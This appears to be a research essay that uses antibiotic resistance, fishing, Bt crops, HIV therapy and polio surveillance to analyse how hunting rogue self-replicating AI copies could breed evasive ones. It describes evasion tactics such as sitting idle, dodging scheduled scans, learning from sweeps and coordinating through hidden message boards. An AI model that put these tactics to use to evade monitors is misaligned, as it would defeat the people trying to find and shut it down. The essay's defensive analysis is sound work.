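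There are other reasons for caution. In *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, Bull and Antia (2022) argue that the theory relies heavily on one trade-off between transmission, death and recovery. If something other than the host's death limits a virus's spread, keeping hosts alive may not favour deadlier strains. In the experiments reported in *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, unvaccinated chickens were also less likely to fall ill, and shed less virus, when they were infected by vaccinated birds rather than unvaccinated ones.

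The closest equivalent for rogue AI is a defence that limits the damage a copy does but leaves the copy running. An owner might wipe a copy that uses so much computing that the server slows down. If the owner instead installs software that protects the server's normal work, the copy survives, and copies that use a lot of computing can outgrow those that use less. The resulting population would get more done but also be easier to notice.

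Hunting has the opposite effect, because it makes conspicuous activity more dangerous for a copy. Marek's disease is therefore weak evidence about what removal would favour. A deadlier virus also isn't more capable generally, since growing faster inside a chicken doesn't help it do anything else.

### Timid fish

Fishing is a closer match for hunting rogue AI because it removes the animals it catches. In the experiment described in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing*, researchers fished several semi-natural ponds for carp that had never encountered anglers. Selection acted much more strongly on boldness, the willingness to take risks while feeding, than on how fast young fish grew. Boldness and growth were only modestly correlated, so the researchers expected that angling could make carp more timid without changing their growth much.

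Anglers also catch bolder bass and brown trout more often, according to the review *Behavioural responses to human‐induced change*. But fish can become harder to catch after being hooked once, through learning or because they feed less, so timidity in a fished population may not be inherited.

Bait attracts fish that are searching for food, so the survivors tend to be those that search less. The evolutionary model in *Evolutionary effects of fishing gear on foraging behavior and life‐history traits* predicts that fishing with bait leads to lower feeding rates. A rogue copy that was timid in the same way would probe fewer machines and find fewer places to spread.

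The outcome also depends on how people fish. Simulations in *Consistent Selection towards Low Activity Phenotypes When Catchability Depends on Encounters* show that passive gear, such as gill nets that fish swim into, removes the most active fish. Largemouth bass may be an exception, since whether anglers catch them seems to depend more on aggression than on activity.

Removal can even produce bolder animals. In *Size-selective mortality fosters ontogenetic changes in collective risk-taking behaviour in zebrafish*, researchers bred separate lines of fish, removing the smallest fish from some and the largest from others in each generation. After the larval stage, the line that lost its small fish was bolder than an unselected line, possibly because bold fish eat more and grow out of danger sooner. The line that lost its large fish did not differ in boldness from the unselected line.

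A hunt that mostly caught newly installed copies might similarly favour copies that spread quickly before anyone noticed them. The usual expectation from fishing is still that the surviving population would be quieter and do less, and the slow growth of many resistant bacteria supports this. But some of those bacteria later grew faster again without losing resistance, so a quiet lineage of rogue AI might eventually speed up too.

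### Capability from newer models

A population of rogue AIs can become more capable without selection if its copies switch to a newer base model. Palisade ran the same replication test on successive models from three families, which gives an idea of how large the improvement could be.

| Older model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
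| GPT-5 | 0% | GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | Qwen3.6-35B | 13% |

The two Qwen models have the same number of parameters, so switching from one to the other should require little or no extra hardware. The newer model made a working copy in only 4 of 31 runs and the older one in none of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the newer model is better at breaking in is much clearer. It took full control of the target in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for the older model.

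A copy could carry only the Qwen models with it, since the others run on company servers. Nearly all of the improvement across the Claude models was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight.

Selection is unlikely to match such jumps. A rogue copy could install a better model in an afternoon, whereas in Hintze's experiment with random changes to the weights, scores improved only a little over as many as 5,000 generations. At three days per generation, that would take 41 years, though the experiment's models were tiny and are a poor guide to the exact pace.

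This makes it easy to attribute a rise in capability to the wrong cause. Suppose 90 of 100 copies use an old model that succeeds at some task 20% of the time, and ten use a new one that succeeds 60% of the time, so the average is 24%. A year later there are still 100 copies, but 80 use the new model and the average is 52%. The average success rate has more than doubled, although neither model has improved.

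Hunting might have caused the shift to the new model, if hunters found copies of the old one more easily. But copies that nobody hunted would have good reason to upgrade too, and criminals launching new copies would probably choose the best model available. Malware presents a similar problem. Malicious programs grew longer while antivirus companies hunted them, but so did ordinary software. To separate the two causes, investigators would need to know whether old lineages switched models or were replaced by lineages that already used the new one.

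Hunting could also slow upgrades. Downloading a new model creates traffic that a cautious copy avoids, and a copy that stays idle for months may miss several releases.

Hunting and upgrades together could also produce stealthy, capable copies, even if hunting never favours skill. Hunting could favour copies with cautious instructions while they still run a weak model and do little harm. Those instructions are plain text, so a lineage could keep them when it installs a stronger model. The new model might follow them more reliably than the old one did, or it might rewrite them and lose the caution that had let the lineage survive.

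## Which ways of suppressing breed evasion

Hunters can't control how much rogue copies vary, but they can decide how hard to hunt, which methods to use and how long to continue. Doctors and farmers have been making the same decisions for decades. Some of their campaigns bred resistance within a few years, while others have suppressed a virus or an insect for much longer with almost no resistance.

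### Middling pressure can be the worst

Paul Ehrlich, a pioneer of drug treatment for infections, advised doctors to hit hard, and Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, told them to use enough of it. A high dose leaves microbes less time to produce resistant mutants but, like aggressive cancer treatment, it also removes the mutants' competitors. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, combine the two effects in one formula:

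> chance of resistance = 1 − e^(−(D + S))

D covers mutants that appear during treatment. It is the rate at which they appear times each one's chance of escaping extinction, summed over the whole course. S covers the n mutants present at the start and equals −n × ln(1 − p), where p is each one's chance of escaping extinction. The formula resembles the one for evolutionary rescue, but here p rises as competitors disappear. A higher dose therefore leads to fewer mutants but gives each one a better chance of escaping.

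The risk of drug resistance is highest at intermediate doses, which Day and Read call perhaps the most robust finding in the experimental literature. Without the drug, ordinary microbes keep resistant mutants rare, while an extreme dose kills even the mutants.

Doctors can use only part of the range of doses, because too little drug doesn't work and too much poisons the patient. The best dose is then at one end of the usable range, but which end depends on the drug and the microbe. In Day and Read's simulations, changing a single number switched the best dose from one end to the other. The highest tolerable dose was best if it still slowed the resistant strain; otherwise, the lowest effective dose was best. When even the highest tolerable dose didn't slow the resistant strain, high doses led to few but very large outbreaks of it, while low doses led to more outbreaks, most of them too small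 to matter.

The earlier model of rogue AI has a similar peak if copies compete for machines. Suppose there are only 1,000 suitable machines, and growth slows in proportion to the share already occupied. When all the machines are free, clumsy copies grow at 0.50 per week and evasive ones at 0.30. Hunters remove evasive copies a quarter as fast as clumsy ones. The last column gives the net growth rate of the first few evasive copies once the number of clumsy copies has stabilized.

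| Removal rate of clumsy copies, per week | Clumsy copies | Net growth of evasive copies, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 800 | +0.035 |
| 0.25 | 500 | +0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.175 |
| 0.80 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0 | −0.075 |

The worst removal rate is 0.50, which is just enough to clear out the clumsy copies and leave every machine to the evasive ones. If machines were unlimited, there would be no peak, because evasive copies would grow at 0.30 per week without a hunt and more slowly the harder people hunted. The case for a light hunt therefore depends entirely on competition for machines, and it disappears if hunters can raise the removal rate above 1.20.

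### Weak pressure selects too

A hunt too weak to shrink a population can still change its make-up. Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, grew susceptible and resistant bacteria together for up to 80 generations. Depending on the drug and the mutation, the resistant bacteria increased their share of the population at anything from 1/4 to 1/230 of the concentration that stops susceptible ones from growing. These doses slowed the susceptible bacteria's growth without killing them.

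New mutants arose at low doses as well. The researchers grew 20 cultures of susceptible *Salmonella* in streptomycin at a quarter of the inhibitory concentration. After 400 generations, every culture contained some bacteria that could withstand more than eight times that concentration.

The lowest dose that favoured resistance depended mostly on how much the resistance slowed growth. A weak dose favours resistance only if it slows growth less than the drug does, while a lethal dose favours even resistance that slows growth a lot, because the competitors die. The dose can also affect how resistance evolves. *Evolution of high-level resistance during low-level antibiotic exposure* (Wistrand-Yuen, Knopp and colleagues, 2018) found that *Salmonella* under weak pressure became highly resistant by accumulating several mutations with small effects, whereas lethal doses selected only for mutations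 in one gene.

The rogue AI model has a similar threshold when machines are unlimited. If hunters remove evasive copies a quarter as fast as clumsy ones, evasion that slows growth by 0.20 per week is an advantage only when the removal rate of clumsy copies exceeds about 0.27 per week. If evasion slows growth by only 0.02, the threshold falls to about 0.027, a rate at which the average clumsy copy survives for about nine months. On crowded machines, even evasion that would otherwise slow growth a lot can be an advantage under light hunting, as in the table, because a copy with nowhere to spread gives up little growth by hiding.

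Routine virus scanning and abuse checks by hosting companies could therefore favour forms of evasion that take few resources before anyone organised a hunt. These forms would also last longest if the hunt stopped.

### HIV under three drugs

In nearly all patients, HIV became resistant to the first drugs used against it within six months. Combinations of three drugs, introduced in 1995, worked far better. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard explanation. Each drug alone should be strong enough that an infected cell infects, on average, fewer than one other cell. A virus that resists one drug therefore still declines under the other two, and it is very unlikely to acquire all the necessary mutations in a single round of copying.

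*Lack of Detectable HIV-1 Molecular Evolution during Suppressive Antiretroviral Therapy* (Kearney, Spindler and colleagues, 2014) compared the virus in 14 patients before and after they started treatment, following some of them for up to 15 years. It found no sign of continuing replication. When patients stopped treatment after long suppression, the virus that came back had barely changed from the virus they had before treatment. *Establishment and stability of the latent HIV-1 DNA reservoir* (Brodin, Zanini and colleagues, 2016) likewise found no evidence of evolution in the viral DNA that remained in ten patients after 3 to 18 years of treatment.

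Antiretroviral treatment of HIV is the clearest example of indefinite suppression that doesn't breed evasion. The virus survives in long-lived cells, but it doesn't replicate, so it produces no new variants for the drugs to select. It remains dangerous because the drugs don't remove those cells. According to *Unique CD8+ T Cell Populations Expand during ART*, the virus returns in most people within two to four weeks of stopping treatment.

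Unlike the virus, a rogue copy can change without replicating. Stopping copies from spreading would prevent new lineages, but a copy running on one machine could still study how it is being hunted and rewrite its own instructions. Only copies stored as files and not running would stay unchanged, like the virus in dormant cells.

Combination therapy also sometimes fails. In one trial that Feder and colleagues reanalysed, 79 of 327 patients (24%) had resistant virus within two years. In 35 of those 79, the virus resisted only one of the three drugs, always lamivudine. It should have resisted all three if escape required several mutations at once.

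This is probably because the three drugs don't always act together. They leave the body at different speeds after a missed dose and reach some organs better than others. Wherever or whenever lamivudine is the only drug present, a virus that resists it can multiply and then acquire further mutations. Resistance is therefore most likely to develop against the drug with the best coverage, and the remedy is to improve the coverage of the others. When the trial replaced one of the weaker drugs with a version that lasted longer and reached more of the body, only 19 of 326 patients (6%) developed resistance.

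How HIV becomes resistant to drug combinations is not settled. In Feder and colleagues' simulations, missed doses explained why resistance came in steps but not why it kept appearing after years of successful treatment. The drugs' uneven reach within the body explained both, but only for lamivudine. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* raises the possibility that one mutation is often enough for the virus to escape, and that combinations work mainly by keeping the viral population small, so that fewer mutations occur.

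Newer drug combinations do even better. In programmes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supports, more than 96% of people on treatment have HIV suppressed, according to CDC's *Monitoring HIV Drug Resistance Fact Sheet*. But WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024) reports that resistance to dolutegravir, now a mainstay of treatment, is appearing more often than it did in trials, at 3.9% to 8.6% in the surveys that countries submitted.

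### Several ways of finding the same copy

The equivalent for hunters is to use several independent detection methods, such as monitoring network traffic and tracing payments. How much this helps depends on whether each method would be enough alone. Suppose a population of 1,000 copies grows at a rate of 0.50 per week, and hunters use two methods. Copies learn to evade either method by accident at a rate of 0.0001 per week, without slowing their growth.

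| | Each method removes 0.30 per week | Each method removes 0.60 per week |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth of copies that evade neither | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Net growth of copies that evade one | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Chance that a lasting lineage escapes | 55% | 0.03% |

In the first case, a copy that evades one method can multiply, and its descendants have plenty of time to find a way around the other. In the second, its lineage shrinks and will almost certainly die out before that happens. Doubling the strength of each method cuts the risk by a factor of more than 1,000.

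Both methods also have to cover the same machines. If data centres monitored only their GPUs and offices only their networks, each method would work alone, as lamivudine did, and copies could learn to evade them one at a time.

Reasoning agents weaken this lesson more than any other in this section. The 0.03% figure is based on the assumption that copies stumble on each trick separately. A copy that read about both methods could prepare for both before meeting either. But it would have to know about both, and survivors would find it harder to work out why other copies had vanished if there were several possible causes.

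### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Six years after penicillin came into use, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples in British hospitals were resistant to it. But most human vaccines still work decades after their introduction. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, give two main reasons for the difference.

Vaccines let the immune system attack microbes while there are still few of them. People usually take a drug once they feel ill, when the microbes in their bodies are numerous, varied and already spreading to others. Timing can matter even with the same drug. Zidovudine alone routinely leads to resistance in people who already have HIV, but it cut healthcare workers' risk of infection fivefold when they took it straight after exposure to the virus.

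Vaccines also prompt the body to attack many targets. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has around 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A microbe that evaded one person's antibodies would gain little advantage in the next person.

The vaccines that microbes have escaped lacked at least one of these features, which supports the argument. The vaccine for Marek's disease let the virus multiply and spread. Protection from the hepatitis B vaccine depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and any of several single mutations can let the virus escape. Newer whooping cough vaccines have fewer targets than the old ones and may not prevent transmission. Strains that lack one of those targets have become more common.

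For rogue AI, acting early means stopping a copy from installing itself, or finding it before it launches another. Securing machines in advance should therefore breed less evasion than cleaning them up afterwards. Differences between companies' defences would also help, because a trick that worked at one company might fail at the next. A model that could study each network before acting would gain more from its tricks than a microbe does, but studying would take time and might lead to its detection.

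A single change in a rogue copy's behavior could defeat several detection methods at once. Kennedy and Read describe a similar case in fish farming. Farmers vaccinate salmon and trout against the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* with a vaccine that has multiple targets, but four lineages escaped it, each through a single mutation that stopped the bacteria from making the whip-like tails they swim with. Sitting idle could work this way for a rogue copy because it reduces network traffic, processor use and file transfers together. Three monitors that all look for activity may therefore provide little more protection than one, and searching disks for model files would add more protection than another activity monitor.

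### Insecticidal crops and the pink bollworm

Since 1996, farmers have grown crops that use genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) to produce proteins that kill certain insects. The plants make these proteins all season over vast areas, and in 1997 experts predicted from models that pests could become resistant in as little as three years.

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) counts 73 cases from the crops' first 25 years, each covering one pest species, one Bt protein and one country. Cases of practical resistance, in which more than half of the insects in some population were resistant and the crop was less well protected, rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. Of the other cases, 17 showed early signs of resistance and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik 2025) raises the totals to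 80 cases, 30 of them with practical resistance.

The main defence against resistance is the refuge, an area of ordinary crops where susceptible insects survive. It works best when resistance is recessive, meaning an insect is resistant only if it inherits the resistant gene from both parents. If one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant, only about one insect in a million has two and can survive on the Bt crop. Without a refuge, these survivors mate with each other and all their offspring are resistant. If there is a refuge nearby, they nearly always mate with susceptible insects from it, and the Bt crop kills the offspring because they have just one resistant copy.

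*Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares what happened to one cotton pest in three countries. In India, the government required farmers to plant at least 20% ordinary cotton, but they largely ignored the rule. Farmers began legally planting Bt cotton in 2002, and researchers found resistance in insects collected in 2008. Cotton with two Bt proteins was introduced in 2006, and resistance to it was also widespread by 2015.

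China had no refuge rule, and resistance began to rise between 2008 and 2010. Many farmers then switched to cheaper hybrid seed, which produced about 25% ordinary plants mixed in with the Bt ones. Resistance fell, although hardly any farmers had planted the seed for that purpose.

Most Arizona growers planted the required refuges for the first ten years, and the pink bollworm stayed susceptible. From 2006 the state replaced refuges with sterile moths, releasing 11.4 billion of them by 2014. A wild moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring. Inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls between 2010 and 2018, and the US Department of Agriculture then declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas. Tabashnik credits the eradication with an 82% cut in insecticide use on cotton.

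Resistance had a similar genetic basis in all three countries, so Fabrick and colleagues conclude that differences in management explain the different outcomes. China's reversal after its seed mix changed supports their conclusion, although a comparison of three countries is not a controlled experiment.

Refuges themselves would be useless against rogue AI. Copies don't mate, so the presence of clumsy copies wouldn't make an evasive copy's descendants any clumsier, and unwatched servers would only give both kinds more room to multiply. If copies shared what they learned, evasive habits would spread instead of being diluted.

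Releasing sterile moths has no good equivalent against rogue AI either. As wild moths become rarer, the same number of sterile ones makes up a larger share of possible mates, so the method becomes more effective as the population shrinks towards zero. By contrast, the last few copies of a rogue AI are usually the hardest to find. Decoy machines could absorb some of the agents' attempts to copy themselves, but agents, unlike moths, might learn to recognise the decoys.

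The lesson from India and China does apply to rogue AI. A hunt would depend on thousands of companies and millions of households, and many would ignore a rule that cost them money and mainly protected others. Defences that people want for other reasons, such as equipment that is cheaper or more reliable as well as harder to take over, would probably reach more machines.

Tabashnik also compares how two countries introduced cotton with two Bt proteins. Australian growers switched to it completely in 2004, while their pests were still susceptible to the first protein, and the pests remained susceptible to both. American growers began planting it in 2003, a year after researchers found corn earworms resistant to the first protein, and kept growing single-protein cotton alongside it for eight years. This let the insects adapt to one protein at a time, and corn earworms are now resistant to both.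 The two countries' pests were different species, and Australia required far larger refuges at first, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

Hunters might likewise do better to introduce new detection methods together, while the old ones still work. This matters even more if copies can reason, because each time hunters introduce a single method, survivors can compare which copies disappeared before and after for clues to what it detects. The drawback is that copies that a finished method could have caught would keep running until the other methods were ready.

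### Sparing some copies on purpose

In adaptive therapy, doctors reduce or pause a cancer drug once the tumour has shrunk, so that drug-sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones. It is a form of the containment that Hansen and colleagues analysed, and it can work even if resistance doesn't slow the cells' growth.

Sparing clumsy copies could likewise slow the growth of evasive ones in the crowded-machine model. If hunters held the number of clumsy copies at 800, evasive copies would double about every 20 weeks. If hunters instead removed clumsy copies at a rate of 0.50 per week, evasive copies would soon double every four weeks. But this advantage depends on several conditions that may not hold.

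Sparing clumsy copies would hold back evasive ones only if both needed the same scarce machines and the clumsy copies kept newcomers out, for instance by using all of a GPU's memory. If evasive copies mostly ran on small devices that the clumsy ones didn't use, sparing the clumsy ones would achieve nothing.

The copies would also have to remain rivals, which is less certain than with tumour cells because AI agents can negotiate. Claude Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce in Anthropic's test, and copies of the Toronto worm divided up their work from the start. If copies shared machines or passed on warnings, the spared population would help the others instead of holding them back.

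Finally, clumsy copies would have to stay clumsy for restraint to work. Sparing 800 copies for a year gives them about 42,000 copy-weeks in which to become evasive. At the earlier rate of 0.0001 per week, that would produce about four new evasive variants a year, and copies that could reason might produce many more. Hunters would also need to measure both clumsy and evasive copies accurately. Because there is no evidence yet that rogue copies would compete at all, deliberate restraint seems unlikely to be worth the risk.

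### Unpredictable searches

The bacteria could evolve to stay dormant through ampicillin because every exposure lasted the same time. Hunters who can't search continuously can at least avoid a fixed schedule. Suppose they search one day a week, removing active copies at an average rate of 0.60 per week. If they always search on Monday, a copy that stays idle on Mondays loses a seventh of its growth but is never found, so its net growth rises from −0.10 to +0.43 per week.

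If hunters search on random days, a copy that sits idle one day in seven avoids only a seventh of the searches, and net growth improves from −0.10 to about −0.09. Choosing days at random takes hunters little effort, and a copy can't predict a truly random date, however well it reasons. But a copy could still react if it noticed a search starting, so random timing works only when the search is hard to notice or finishes quickly.

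### Cutting off new copies

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from spreading or acting, from neutralisation, which removes the threat permanently. Dormant copies may remain on scattered devices, so lifting containment without neutralisation could bring back the original threat, much as HIV can rebound when a patient stops treatment.

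People can also release new copies. In the earlier example with 20 new clumsy copies a week, the chance of a lasting evasive lineage within five years was 40%. If arrests and closed accounts cut the supply to two a week, the population would settle at four instead of 40, and the risk would fall to about 5%. Arrests and account closures don't depend on how well a running copy hides, so they don't directly favour stealthy copies.

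Cutting off the supply completely would be much harder, since nobody can recall an open-weight model from private disks. It also helps less once existing copies can replicate reliably without outside help.

### A short, overwhelming effort

Where eradication is possible, a fast campaign gives copies little time to vary or learn. Suppose hunters sweep once a week, each sweep removes 90% of copies, and survivors then grow at 0.50 per week. A population of 1,000 falls to 100 after the first sweep, about 16 after the second, three after the third, and probably none after the fourth.

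But if the survivors of the first sweep work out how it found the others, and later sweeps remove only 30%, the population then grows by about 15% a week. The first sweep matters most because it is the only one that copies have had no chance to study. Hunters would therefore want to prepare quietly, act everywhere at once and have a second method ready. The police removal of Emotet came close to this by setting a single uninstall date for every infected computer.

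This conflicts with some current advice. Gruetzemacher recommends that governments respond to a hostile AI in planned steps. They would first increase monitoring and isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and computing infrastructure, and in the worst case cut off power. Restraint is reasonable, since losing power could threaten people on life support. But gradual escalation resembles the giant plate's bands of increasing antibiotic, which let bacteria adapt one step at a time. A hostile AI could also learn from each step what to expect next. Governments could reduce the problem by preparing the later steps in advance and starting with the mildest one likely to eliminate the AI.

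An overwhelming effort that fails can leave hunters worse off. If machines are scarce, the surviving copies take over those that the other copies were using, much as high drug doses in Day and Read's model led to rare but very large outbreaks. Success also takes time to confirm. Arizona's inspectors kept opening cotton bolls for eight years after they last found larvae.

Some defences would hold up even if copies understood them completely. Gruetzemacher argues for relying on physical and mathematical limits, such as hand-operated power controls and hardware that lets an autonomous system operate only with cryptographic permission. An AI that understood this hardware would still have to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, and each attempt would risk exposing the AI. But most existing computers don't have such hardware, so rogue copies could use older machines for years.

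## Telling fewer copies from better hidden ones

Hunters would probably judge a campaign by how many copies they find, but that number can mislead them. Suppose they find 100 copies in January and 50 in June. If they find half of all copies each month, the population has shrunk from 200 to 100. But if the remaining copies hide better and hunters find only 10% of them in June, the population has grown from 200 to 500. The number of finds is the number of copies multiplied by the chance of finding each one, so hunters can't work out either figure from the number of finds alone.

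Conversely, a better detector can make a shrinking population of copies appear to grow. If it raised the chance of finding each copy from 20% to 60% while the population fell from 1,000 to 500, the number found would rise from 200 to 300.

### The chlamydia that two tests missed

In 2006, the researchers Ripa and Nilsson noticed an unexpected 25% drop in chlamydia cases in Halland County, Sweden. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* recounts how they ran samples through both their usual test and a second one that targets a different gene. In 13% of the samples, only the second test detected chlamydia. A mutant strain had lost the stretch of DNA that two widely used tests targeted.

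A missing piece of DNA let the mutant escape the tests without any new ability. Doctors treat people who test positive, so testing removed other strains and spared the mutant. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* says this gave the mutant a selective advantage and that it may have spread for about five years before anyone noticed.

*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared counties that used different chlamydia tests. In counties using either of two tests that missed a mutant strain, the share of positive results fell from 7.8% in early 2004 to 6.7% in early 2006. In counties using a third test that could detect it, the share stayed at about 7.8%. Among the counties sampled, the mutant made up 20% to 64% of cases in the first group and 7% to 19% in the second. The mutant may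 have been present for longer in the worst-affected county, so missed diagnoses may not explain the whole difference.

Security companies could make the same comparison. If discoveries of rogue AI dropped only at companies that used a particular detection product, evasion of that product would explain the drop better than a shrinking population would.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in the next catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists from independent detection systems:

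> estimated population = found by system A × found by system B ÷ found by both

Suppose network monitoring finds 60 copies, payment tracing finds 50, and 15 copies are on both lists. Payment tracing therefore found a quarter of the copies that network monitoring found. If it also found a quarter of the rest, there are 200 copies in total, and 105 are on neither list.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) lists the conditions for this formula. The population must not change between the two counts, every individual must be equally easy to find, the systems must work independently, and nobody may mistake one individual for another. Hunting can break the first condition. If hunters shut down each copy as soon as one system finds it, the other system can't find it too, so the overlap is too small and the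 formula gives far too high an estimate. To avoid this, hunters would have to run both systems over the same period and compare the lists before removing anything.

Copies that evade both systems cause the opposite error. If 300 more copies were invisible to both, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 200, although the true number was 500.

Even partial evasion distorts the estimate. In the next example, 400 copies are running throughout, and each system finds half of the clumsy copies and a tenth of the evasive ones.

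| Evasive share | Found by each system | Found by both | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 50% | 120 | 52 | 277 |
| 75% | 80 | 28 | 229 |
| 100% | 40 | 4 | 400 |

Each system finds 80% fewer copies even though the population hasn't changed. The population estimate is more accurate, but it is still 43% too low when three quarters of the copies are evasive. It recovers at the end because all the copies are then equally hard to find. Hunters who stopped counting halfway through would wrongly conclude that the population was shrinking.

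*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because researchers can't tell from two whether being on one makes an individual more likely to be on the other. Dulce Rubio and her colleagues used three lists to estimate deaths in the Gaza Strip from October 2023 to June 2024. Their figure of 59,441 was about 26% above the official count and 10% below previous estimates.

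But however many lists there are, the estimate still depends on an assumption about individuals who are on none of them. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that models can fit the lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. They advise against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify the assumption behind it. Rogue copies might deliberately avoid every known detector, so hunters would often do better to treat the estimate as a minimum.

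### Planting test copies

Hunters could also measure a detector's success rate directly by planting harmless test copies on machines whose owners agree and counting how many it finds. Wang, Lysy and Béliveau (2024), in *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures*, reanalyse a similar test from a US census of homeless people in March 1990. People trained to dress and act as if they were homeless waited at sites in five cities while census workers counted. Wang and colleagues estimate the workers counted 84% of these "plants" in New Orleans, 69% in New York and 22% in Chicago.

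In New York, the workers counted 1,240 people, including some of the 94 plants. Dividing by 0.69 and subtracting the plants gives about 1,700 homeless people at the sites. In Chicago, they counted 11 people and there were only 13 plants, so although the estimate is 37, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 156.

A small test would still reveal a large change. If a detector finds 10 of 20 planted copies, its true success rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, but it is almost certainly not 10%.

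The calculation assumes that planted copies are as easy to find as real ones. But hunters would naturally model the planted copies on those they had already caught, which are the easy ones to find. In the example that opened this section, the detector might still find half of the planted copies in June. Hunters would then estimate that 100 real copies were running when there were 500.

Basing test copies on the most recent captures would help, and so would asking a capable model to redesign some of them to avoid detection. But for safety, test copies should not be able to replicate, so they would lack the large file transfers that expose some real copies. That would make them harder to find than real copies and raise the estimate.

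### Signals that don't require catching a copy

Hidden copies still use computing power. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents an organisation thinks it has shut down could persist as a "shadow population, consuming resources". A cloud company could look for these agents by comparing the electricity its GPUs use with what its customers' jobs should need. But if it can account for the power use of 10,000 GPUs only to within 1%, 100 busy GPUs could go unnoticed. Idle copies and copies on household devices would be even harder to detect this way.

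Agents also leave traces on other people's websites. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that, after the wiki OpenAI's agents had used as a message board was discovered, outside researchers found that the agents had reached at least 12 more sites. That raised questions about the company's own monitoring. Comparing the researchers' list with any list the company had made would roughly indicate how many sites both had missed.

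Hunters would get the clearest evidence by choosing machines at random, rather than following alerts, and searching them completely, including the disks. If they found nothing on 1,000 machines, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of machines held a copy. Among a million machines, up to about 3,000 could still hold one.

### Polio without paralysis

Israel found a hidden polio epidemic in 2013 because it was testing sewage. Since 2005 the country had used only injected polio vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does less than the oral vaccine to stop the virus from spreading. On 28 May, a laboratory detected wild poliovirus in sewage from Rahat, a Bedouin town in the south. Tests of older samples showed it had been there since at least February. By September, 87 of 220 sewage samples from around the country had tested positive, according to *Vaccination uptake and income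 inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign*.

*Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population* (Yaari, Kaliner and colleagues, 2016) estimates that 42% of Bedouin children under ten in southern Israel, or roughly 25,000, had caught the virus by the end of 2014, with a plausible range of 22% to 65%. Yet doctors reported no cases of paralysis. *Environmental Surveillance for Poliovirus and Other Enteroviruses* gives a usual rate of one paralysed patient per 200 infections, which would have meant about 125 cases. For the Israeli outbreak, it cites an assumed rate of one in 7,000, which would have meant three or four.

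The vaccine had suppressed the symptom that doctors were watching for, so the usual count of cases stayed at zero while the infection spread, even though the virus had not evolved to be stealthier. Software that protects a server's performance could likewise hide rogue copies from the server's owner.

Sewage tests showed that the virus was present but not how many people had it, since no known method converts sewage readings into a number of infections. Yaari and colleagues based their estimate on stool samples, mostly from healthy children. In July 2013, 51 of 895 samples from Bedouin children were positive. Unexplained computing use would similarly show that rogue copies were present but not how many there were. Random inspections could help estimate the number, as the stool samples did.

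### Companies find intruders sooner

The longest-running measure of how well intruders hide is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant publishes the median dwell time for the break-ins it investigates each year. The median in its first report, in 2011, was 416 days, according to RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*.

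| Year | Median dwell time, in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 (first report) | 416 |
| 2012 | 243 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The 2012 figure comes from eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), and the 2014 to 2021 figures come from SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact*. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Kutscher (2025) in *M-Trends 2025*, and the latest comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

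Dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, fell by about 97% over more than a decade of growing defence. It should have risen if removing the careless intruders simply left stealthier ones. It fell partly because companies got better at looking. They made 6% of the discoveries themselves in the first report and 52% in 2025. Intruders may also have become stealthier, but if so, defenders improved faster.

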